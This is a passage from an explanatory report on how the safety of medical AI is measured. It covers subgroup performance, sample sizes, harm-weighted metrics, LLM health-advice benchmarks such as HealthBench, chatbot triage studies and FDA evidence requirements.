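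2. For each possible size, the algorithm finds the subset of patients on whom it expects the model to do worst, judging by those features. The model's AUC was 0.986 on everyone and 0.919 on the worst 5%.
3. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable performance. The researchers used 0.944, the AUC of a baseline model, and found that the worst 10% of stays fell below it.
4. A second algorithm looks for short descriptions, of up to three features, that separate this subset from everyone else.
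5. The evaluator measures the model's performance on all the patients who fit each description and keeps the groups that fall clearly below the minimum.

This produced 13 groups. The worst was 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81, and another was 306 patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure, with an AUC of 0.83. Nine of the 13 groups combined two features, so checking one feature at a time would not have picked them out. But the groups overlap heavily, and eight of them involve lung disease or respiratory failure, so there are probably far fewer than 13 separate problems.

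When the researchers added training data from the worst group the search had found, the model's AUC improved both for that group and overall.

A more thorough program, SliceFinder, tested all 34,716 combinations of up to two features and reported 748 weak groups, including all 13 that AFISP had found. In simulated data with one planted weak group, SliceFinder found the group in 95% of trials and AFISP in 83%, though with 50 trials the difference may be due to chance. AFISP is much faster when there are many features, and its list is short enough for a clinician to read. For a safety check, though, possibly missing one planted group in six is a serious drawback, even in a faster method.

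Neither program could have found the chest drains, which the X-ray records did not mention, or a weakness on a disease that no test patient had. A low AUC in a group of very sick patients can also be hard to interpret. Such patients resemble one another, so they are hard for any model to rank, and the AUC does not measure how many deteriorations the model would miss.

The p-values for the 13 groups also look too small. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001 for every group, yet the 95% interval for one of them runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the 0.944 minimum. They also used the same patients to find the groups and to test them. A hospital should therefore treat the 13 groups as provisional findings and check them on new patients.

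### How many patients a subgroup needs

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly this many patients with the disease:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 138. Most people screened don't have the disease, so they don't count toward n. If 0.8% of people have it, finding 138 cases means screening 17,250 people in the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of everyone screened, the study needs about 345,000 people, more than three times as many as the Swedish breast screening trial enrolled. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of people needed.

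The required sample is much smaller where disease is common. About 14% of the emergency hip X-rays in Adelaide showed a fracture, so the same calculation for a subgroup making up 5% of patients gives about 20,000 X-rays.

Testing the detector on abnormal bones is harder, because they accounted for only 3 of the 200 fractures in the reader study. At that rate, a study would need about 9,200 fractures to include 138 in abnormal bones. The hospital's 11-year collection had about 5,500. The researchers would have to pool data from several hospitals or seek out patients with Paget's disease. Patients from a specialist clinic may have more advanced disease than those who arrive in an emergency department, so the result might not apply to emergency patients.

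Small samples are still worth testing because they can reveal a serious failure, even though they cannot establish safety. If a model finds 4 of 10 cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 12% to 74%, which is very wide but still excludes a required sensitivity of 90%. If the model finds all 10, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 69%.

Checking whether performance differs between groups takes even more data. *The future of multimorbidity management in the older adults* (2026) proposes that clinical approval should depend on performance gaps between groups staying below a preset limit, such as 5%. If sensitivity is about 90% in both groups, a developer would need about 277 patients with the disease in each group to measure the gap to within five percentage points. The proposal applies to intersecting groups, such as older people in poverty, and few test sets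 would include that many patients with the disease from each one. A single limit for every model would also not account for how dangerous each kind of error is.

### Testing many groups at once

If a model works equally well for everyone and an evaluator tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look significantly worse by luck. At the same level, about 1,700 of SliceFinder's 34,716 combinations would look significantly worse by luck.

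The standard remedy is a stricter cut-off for p-values. AFISP uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which starts by dividing 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, the next smallest below 0.0026, and so on. This prevents most false alarms, but it also makes real failures harder to detect, especially in small groups. That is often a bad choice in safety work, because an overlooked failure can injure patients, while a false alarm leads to some extra checking.

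Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating subgroup results as exploratory rather than as tests of a hypothesis. Auditors look for possible failures without giving much weight to statistical significance, then confirm the important ones in a large enough sample. This works if someone funds the second stage. Otherwise the hospital has only a list of suspected failures, like the one involving abnormal bones.

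For groups chosen in advance, a developer can reverse the burden of proof by showing that even the lowest plausible sensitivity in each group meets the safety requirement. This needs no correction for testing multiple groups, because a single failing group blocks approval. But with 20 groups, a good model will often fail in one of them by chance unless every sample is large.

### Weighting errors by harm

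Even with enough patients in every group, a count of errors treats a missed fracture and an unnecessary scan as equal. The Stanford results show how much this can matter. Suppose that an emergency department there X-rays 1,000 hips, of which 140 are fractured, and that the model performs as it did in the test:

| | Threshold 0.62 | Threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures | 35 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 105 |
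| Total errors | 35 | 109 |
| Total harm, if one missed fracture equals 10 false alarms | 350 | 145 |

A developer who minimised the total number of errors would choose the threshold that misses a quarter of the fractures. The lower threshold is better if a missed fracture is at least about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and few doctors would dispute that it is.

Choosing a threshold without considering how harmful each type of error is can greatly increase total harm. In *Risk-based Assessment of ML-based Medical Devices*, Haimerl calculated the increase for an invented model with smooth error curves. If one type of error was four times as harmful as the other but the developer chose the threshold as if they were equally harmful, total harm could be more than 50% higher than necessary. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*,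 Haimerl and Reich (2025) found increases of up to 196% when the ratio between the two harms changed tenfold. They also found most of the recent papers they sampled took no account of such differences in harm.

Haimerl acknowledges that the weights are often hard to justify and raise difficult ethical questions. A developer can also make a poor model look good by choosing weights that favor it. It would help to set the weights with clinicians and patients before the test, and to report the results for a range of weights.

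A single weight for all missed cases is also too crude, because a missed collapsed lung is far more dangerous in a patient without a chest drain than in one who has a drain. Even with separate weights, the total harm can look acceptable while most of it falls on a small group, so the developer should also calculate it for each group.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a harm-weighted metric that takes its weight from the decision threshold. If doctors are willing to act when a patient's risk is at least pt, then:

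Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and n the number of people tested. With a threshold of 10%, pt/(1 − pt) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The table shows a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
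| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| False positives divided by 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Net benefit | +0.08 | −0.002 |

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so in the second group the model is slightly worse than no model, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the first. Only 9 of the 108 people it flags there (8.3%) have the disease, which is below the 10% at which doctors had agreed to act.

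Net benefit can show that a model isn't worth using for some subgroups, but only if it is calculated for each one. If a clinic saw equal numbers of people from these two groups, the model's overall net benefit would be +0.039, which wouldn't show that the second group gained nothing.

Comparing net benefit between groups is less informative, because the maximum in each group equals the disease's prevalence there. A perfect model would score 0.10 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. A low value may therefore mean only that the disease is rare in that group. Within one group, net benefit ranks models in the same order as a count of harm-weighted errors, provided both use the same exchange rate. That rate is equally hard to choose for either measure. A frail patient for whom a biopsy is risky might reasonably want a different rate from a healthy patient.

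A positive net benefit also does not show that a model improves on existing care. At the 0.62 threshold, the hip detector would have a clearly positive net benefit at Stanford despite missing a quarter of the fractures. Doctors there already read patients' X-rays, so a safety case needs to compare the detector's net benefit with theirs.

### Withholding the tool from a group

When a group fails its test or has too few patients to test, Lee and colleagues would have the hospital choose one of four actions: proceed, gather more evidence, restrict the tool or add safeguards, or stop using it.

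*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends giving a tool only to the groups it serves well. Its first example is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer patients will do on different treatments. The model's developers used data from almost a million women and left men out, because men have about one case for every hundred in women and their disease differs biologically. The paper argues that this benefits women and leaves men no worse off than before, whereas advice based on women's data might harm men. It also argues that making women wait until the model worked for men would greatly disadvantage women without helping men.

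Most of the paper is about a harder case, in which past injustice helps to explain the missing data. Google's DermAssist app identifies skin conditions from photographs. The model behind it was trained on 16,530 samples, of which 46 came from people with the darkest skin type, and the validation data had one such sample out of 4,146. Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that if such an app did more harm than good to people with dark skin, it could still be right to offer it to people with light skin. Their conditions are that the company explains the exclusion openly and urgently collects the missing data, and that the excluded patients get easier access to doctors.

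These conditions may not hold in practice. A company that can sell a version for the majority has less reason to pay for the rest of the data, and Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to guard against this. The claim that excluded patients lose nothing also assumes that their care stays the same. If a hospital employs fewer radiologists because of the model, the patients the model excludes may wait longer for a radiologist.

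Withholding may also deprive people of a tool that would not have harmed them. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) found that such models often outperformed clinicians but lost this advantage in disadvantaged groups, where they were not significantly worse. Where doctors are scarce, a tool that only matches them could still be valuable. But the study warns that local clinicians may fall short of an adequate standard, and a lack of significant difference may only mean the samples were small.

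Evidence about a group can also go out of date, so each model and each new version needs its own test. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (2026) found no statistically meaningful gap for that general-purpose model in one dataset. The model's accuracy was only moderate for all skin tones, so equal performance did not make it suitable for diagnosis on its own.

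Finally, staff have to recognise the excluded patients before running the model. Men with breast cancer are easy to recognise, but patients with Paget's disease of the hip are harder, because a doctor may discover the disease only by reading the X-ray. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) reviews software that tries to recognise such patients automatically. The software detects unusual inputs or estimates the model's uncertainty, and passes doubtful cases to a clinician. The paper points out that this software can fail on the same unusual patients as the model, and advises against relying on it alone where the risk is medium or high.

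### Changing the threshold or adding safeguards

Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy because it doesn't require retraining the model. It works when the model ranks a group's patients well but scores them too low, as at Stanford. It adds false alarms, and it can do little for a group in which the model barely distinguishes ill people from healthy ones.

It also requires data from the group for which data are lacking. With ten patients, a threshold that catches nine of them depends on one person's score. Even the Stanford threshold is based on 40 fractures, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), a review, cautions more generally that a correction that works on a developer's own test data may not work at other hospitals.

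*Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) proposes giving the tool to everyone and adding safeguards in the clinic for groups for whom it may perform poorly. Staff work alongside the model, and the developer uses results from real patients to improve it. For a hip fracture detector, for example, a second radiologist could read every X-ray from a patient with known bone disease, whatever the model's output. Including these patients also lets the hospital collect the data needed to improve the model for them.

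Mitigated deployment exposes patients to a doubtful model while the evidence accumulates, and it relies on staff to catch the model's errors. Staff can miss them, as the inexperienced readers did when they accepted false marks on brain scans. Collecting the evidence can also take many years. Adelaide's figures work out to seven or eight fractures in abnormal bones a year, so one hospital would need about 18 years to reach 138.

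A hospital that takes this approach should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the model. Liu and colleagues suggest "hard stops", minimum performance levels below which staff withdraw the model at once. For small groups, performance figures may come too late, so Lee and colleagues would also start a review after one serious incident or a cluster of similar errors or complaints. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that trials of autonomous AI should evaluate the complete care pathway, with obligations for subgroups fixed in advance.

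The results suggest a fairly simple safeguard for the hip detector. The model raised only one false alarm in 200 intact hips in Adelaide, so the hospital could reasonably send flagged patients to the orthopaedic team sooner. Unflagged X-rays would go to a radiologist as before, and the hospital would not treat a missing flag as evidence that the hip was intact. The model would then leave patients with Paget's disease no worse off, provided that radiologists read unflagged X-rays as carefully as they would without it.

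## Language models that give health advice or summarise patient records

The hip fracture detector gives each X-ray one score, which an evaluator can compare with one reference answer. A large language model, which learns to write by training on vast amounts of text, may produce a full page about a patient. Each statement on that page can be right or wrong, and the most dangerous mistake may be an omission. Developers still want a single number for the page's quality, and they have several ways to get one.

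### A summary that leaves out bleomycin

Bleomycin is a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give patients much more oxygen than room air contains, which can scar the lungs of someone who had bleomycin years earlier. The death rate in published cases is high. The bleomycin may appear only once in a long record, and nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists can all miss it.

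Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use this hypothetical case in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* to ask whether any score could show that a model's pre-operative summary is safe. They do not report how often models make the mistake.

The simplest scores compare the summary with a reference summary written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the two texts share. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match, where each list roughly represents the meaning of one text. Suppose the reference has 200 words, including an eight-word warning about bleomycin. A summary that omits the warning but copies the other 192 words contains 96% of the reference. One that includes the warning but rephrases everything else would score lower on BLEU and ROUGE because it shares fewer words with the reference. Clegg and colleagues conclude that checking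 the summary against the source by hand is so far the only way to find omissions.

### Models that check other models

Checking by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a second language model to judge the first one's output. Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration in which one model, acting as the anaesthetist, summarises the patient's risks. Other models, acting as specialists such as a cardiologist, write their own summaries from the same record. An adjudicator model then scores how well the anaesthetist's summary agrees with each specialist's, from 0 to 100.

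The score is a weighted sum: 30% for coverage of the specialist's risks, 30% for critical items (risks that clinicians have written a rule about in advance), 20% for correctness and precision, 10% for the order of priorities and 10% for the recommended actions. If the anaesthetist's summary breaks a critical rule, its mark for critical items is capped at 0.4 and its total at 69, and a person must review the case.

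Suppose a patient has ten important risks, and the anaesthetist's summary would get full marks except that it omits the bleomycin. With these weights, the result depends on what the other parts of the system do:

| Specialist's summary | Critical rule about bleomycin | Agreement score | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions bleomycin | Yes | 79 at most, reduced to 69 or less | Yes |
| Mentions bleomycin | No | 97 | No |
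| Also omits it | Makes no difference if neither model extracted the entry | 100 | No |

The patient is in equal danger in all three rows, but the score is highest when both models make the same mistake. Two models given the same long record may well overlook the same line, just as a radiologist and an AI reader may miss the same faint tumour.

The adjudicator's arithmetic was also hard to verify. It described coverage as matched items divided by total items, but its instructions did not include that formula. They required it to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. It would also take marks off a summary that said "low oxygen" without giving the figure, although an anaesthetist would understand the danger either way.

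Clegg and colleagues suggest that developers should justify each weight by the harm it relates to, and treat the same kind of error as more or less severe depending on the patient and the operation. They also suggest that ordinary program code should do the calculations, so that people can trace them, and that a person should decide when the evaluators disagree about something critical. These measures are sensible, but the last one cannot help with the case in the third row of the table, where the evaluators agree.

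A metric derived from the hazard, like the York team's count of sudden dose changes, would be more informative here. Testers could take records that mention bleomycin, or add it to records that do not, and count the summaries that include it. Even if all 300 summaries in such a test included it, the true omission rate could still be about 1%. The hospital would need similar tests for other items that are dangerous to omit, such as severe allergies. It could also run a text search for the names of drugs such as bleomycin, which would not be prone to the same errors as the models. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, similarly argue for extra checks on the most critical findings.

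### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known test for health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by doctors. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. An answer's score is its points, after deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

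Suppose a patient who was once treated with bleomycin asks a model how to prepare for an operation. The doctors' criteria for grading the answer might give 10 points for telling the patient to warn the anaesthetist about the drug and 20 points in total for other useful advice. An answer that omits only this warning would score 20 out of 30, or 67%, which is higher than the average of about 61% that OpenAI's model o3 scored on a sample of HealthBench questions. If the doctors had not written a criterion about bleomycin, the same answer would score 100%.

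The grader is itself a language model, GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This agreement supports the grader's marking of the criteria but is not evidence that the criteria cover every dangerous mistake.

HealthBench also has a measure of reliability. The tester asks the model each question several times, then averages the lowest score from each question. Suppose a model's answers to a question score 80% in 19 cases out of 20 and zero in the other. The average score is 76%, but the expected lowest score among ten answers is 48%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that HealthBench scores dropped by a third on this measure. The drop matters for safety because each patient gets only one of the possible answers.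 But the measure uses the same criteria as the average, so it has the same gaps.

Current models do well on these tests. HealthBench Professional is a newer version based on clinicians' questions. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without the product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors' answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of doctors rated answers from a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above doctors' answers. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed.

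These results are substantial, even though OpenAI was testing its own products, but they cover only the quality of the written answers, not what patients did after reading them. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) traced about 89% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to published guidelines. A high score therefore mostly means that an answer follows accepted advice. This is usually good for patients, but the score does not measure whether they recovered.

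### Planting errors in good answers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when an answer becomes dangerous. They had o3 answer benchmark questions, then used another model to introduce one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed warnings against a treatment, and omitted steps. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment.

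On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, altering an answer most often left its score unchanged. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% expected by chance. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has about 11.

Wrong doses were among the errors that the scores reflected least, although the reviewers agreed that they mattered. A doctor writing criteria can require the right drug but cannot list every wrong dose a model might give. The errors were planted, so the results do not show how often models make such mistakes unprompted, but they do show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is free of them.

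Checking each claim against a web search was better at finding planted errors, flagging the error in about 78% of the pairs with tied scores. But it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were correct. If most were false, reviewers would face the same problem as nurses who get too many sepsis alerts.

Another approach is to give no credit to answers that meet too few criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Doctors' answers met about 10 of the 30 on average, so the researchers set 10 as the minimum. An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds 1/21. Eleven leading models met 40% to 52% of the criteria on average but scored 18% to 33% on this metric.

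However, the new metric does not reliably give the safer model the higher score. A model that meets 15 criteria in each of two cases scores 29%, while one that meets 25 in one case and only 5 in the other scores 38%, despite doing badly for one patient. All the criteria also count equally, so an answer can score well by meeting 29 of them but omit the one needed to keep the patient alive. Zheng and colleagues say that the metric is not a complete safety audit and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

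### Missed emergencies in triage tests

One hazard of health chatbots is that a person with an emergency may read the advice and delay seeking care. Several teams have tested whether chatbots direct people to the right kind of care quickly enough, a task doctors call triage.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, launched in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The product had to choose one of four options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The researchers reported that it gave too low an urgency in 52% of emergencies, and news outlets repeated the figure widely. It came from two illnesses:

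| Emergency | Responses | Too low an urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The researchers tested the last four illnesses separately and left them out of the 52%. Including them would lower the rate to 17%. The product gave the wrong advice in seven out of eight asthma cases and the right advice in every stroke case, so neither average is of much use to a patient with either condition. The product also made the opposite mistake, sending people to a doctor in 65% of the cases they could have managed at home.

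Race and sex had no statistically significant effect. In cases that needed a doctor within two days, the product underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, and the figures for women and men were the same. But the data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times White patients' odds of an error, so this is weak evidence of equal safety. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children's care and use in languages other than English among the subjects the team plans to study.

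Other details did affect the product's responses. In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. In one case, a patient described thoughts of suicide and a method. The product showed its crisis message in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added laboratory results and vital signs.

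According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, OpenAI replied that it designed ChatGPT Health for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. The study allowed only one message and required the product to choose an option even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters. They could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave its test cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the results for the four written cases of asthma and ketoacidosis behind the 52%:

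| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Share below "emergency department now" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choice of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Choice of four letters | 21% |

In the rewritten free-text cases, every low rating went to advice to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The graders had to score only the main recommendation, which they counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought this advice was safe, and did not think the patient in the asthma case without test results had to go to the emergency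 department.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots endanger people with emergencies. But conditional advice is safe only if the patient can follow it. Someone with no ketone meter and no same-day appointment has to notice the last part of the sentence and act on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests in which the model can ask questions and receive answers the testers wrote in advance.

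Mental health emergencies are harder to recognise because there is often no measurement to rely on. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. These answers often described severe deterioration but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. All 23 also came with high reported confidence, so sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

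Of the wrong answers in that study, 97% recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. For any one patient, this is safer than recommending care that is not urgent enough, but it could fill emergency departments with people who do not need to be there. The chatbots also had an easier task than they would in practice, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, and people in a crisis seldom write in that much detail.

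### The public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people supply the facts to a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

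The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

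| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 65% | 49% | 56% |

Participants who talked to a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, whichever model they used. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the best course of action less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group.

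Two things went wrong between the first row of the table and the participants' answers. First, participants left out important facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the missing facts. Second, participants failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made one. The chatbots mentioned about two conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of these were correct.

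The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A developer who quoted the 95% would be using the metric least related to patient harm. Patients may die if they wrongly choose to stay at home, even though they could survive not knowing the name of their condition, and the models alone averaged only 56% on that choice. The study found that chatbots did not improve people's choices, despite the models' near-perfect scores for naming conditions. It does not show that chatbots made those choices more dangerous than an internet search would have.

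Tests without human participants did not predict how well people did. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions, while participants were right less than 20% of the time. Language models playing the patients did better than the human participants, and their scores were at best weakly related to how people did on the same scenarios.

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and newer models are more accurate than the three it tested. OpenAI's doctors also found that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at asking for missing information, which was one of the problems in this experiment. A repeat with current models might well give a better result. The participants were also healthy people playing patients, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to describe them well.

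### Assistants inside clinics

A language model may be safer as a check on a clinician's work than as a substitute for it, because a clinician knows which facts matter and can reject a bad suggestion. The most encouraging evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an assistant that Penda built with an OpenAI model. The assistant reviews the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician makes the final decision.

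The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is much stronger evidence of safety than a benchmark score because it covers real patients, how clinicians responded to the warnings, and the mistakes that remained.

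Errors are still an indirect measure of harm. The doctors judged them from the written records, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research.

An average reduction in errors also gives little information about rare dangers. If one patient in 10,000 had ever received bleomycin, a study of this size would include about four of them. A hospital would have to deliberately test an assistant on such patients' records to find out whether it protects them.

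## What regulators ask for and what evidence they receive

Few medical AI products have evidence like that from the Nairobi clinics, where researchers checked the care real patients received. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union rarely insist on it. They usually want performance metrics and a risk analysis, but they seldom make a company show how its metrics relate to those risks.

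### Trials of 1,357 authorised devices

The gap is easiest to measure in the United States, where the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for clinical trials of every device on the list up to 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
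| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

An outcome counted as patient-centred if it was the trial's main measure and mattered directly to patients, such as death, stroke, hospital admission or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Companies that ran a trial therefore mostly used it to produce another performance metric. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

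The researchers used one program to search PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They used another to collect trial numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, then looked for papers that cited those numbers.

This method works best for trials that a company registered before clearance and mentioned in its summary. Academic researchers often test a product after it reaches the market, so the original summary would not mention their trial. A paper about interval cancers, like MASAI's, might not contain any of the outcome words. The search could also miss unregistered studies, companies' unpublished tests, and trials named in summaries that the program could not open.

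The figure of three is therefore probably too low. But even if the search found only one in ten of the trials that measured patient outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the devices. The figure of 34 may be slightly too high, because the paper describes all of these trials as prospective but classifies four as retrospective in its breakdown. The researchers did not run the same search on devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

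Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis. Five reported results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Twenty-five of the trials had fewer than 500 participants. Nearly all excluded children, and some excluded pregnant women or people who did not speak English. Hospitals may still use the devices on these patients.

Companies also test devices on stored data without registering a trial. Those tests might include subgroups, but the public summaries seldom show whether they do. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found demographic details for only 31 (4.5%). Among the 323 with a reported sample size, the median was 300. A subgroup that made up 5% of a sample that size would have 15 people, and only some of them would have the disease. The FDA may have seen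 more detail than it published, but a hospital choosing a product has only the published information.

### Authorisation by comparison

Of those 691 devices, 668 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company names an earlier device with the same intended use and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". If the technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its device is as safe and effective as the earlier one. For software that reads scans, a company can often do this with performance metrics on stored images.

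According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, companies reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of the devices it covers and a retrospective analysis for 68.6%. For the remaining 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier one.

A reviewer who compares a new device with an older one only on average performance can miss both weaknesses the two devices share and weaknesses that are new. In the earlier example of a disease with a usual and a rare form, a new device can match the older one's overall sensitivity while missing every patient with the rare form. The two devices will look equivalent unless the reviewer asks for sensitivity on each form separately. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in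 the evidence can persist through the whole chain of comparisons.

A reasonable argument for the route is that a large outcome trial can take longer than a software version stays in use, and requiring one for every update would keep improvements from patients. This argument is strongest for a small change to a product whose effect on patients has already been measured, and much weaker when nobody has measured that effect for any device in the chain. For new types of device and the highest-risk devices, the FDA has other routes that require the company to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, but few AI devices use them.

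### What the FDA recommends

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, lists performance validation, risk management plans and steps to reduce bias among the draft's subjects. The draft recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals, overall and in relevant subgroups, including those defined by age, sex, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital site and imaging equipment. A company that followed this advice would have to disclose many of the weaknesses that the breast screening and X-ray studies found.

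The draft also covers monitoring after a device enters use. A company that relies on monitoring to control a risk should describe its plan in the submission, including how it will detect and respond to changes in performance. The draft does not create a general duty to monitor every cleared device for drift, a change in performance over time as patients, equipment or practice change.

The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and companies could depart from a final version too. As of February 2026, the FDA had placed the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, the lower-priority group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had warned that the draft might change in response to President Trump's executive order on AI.

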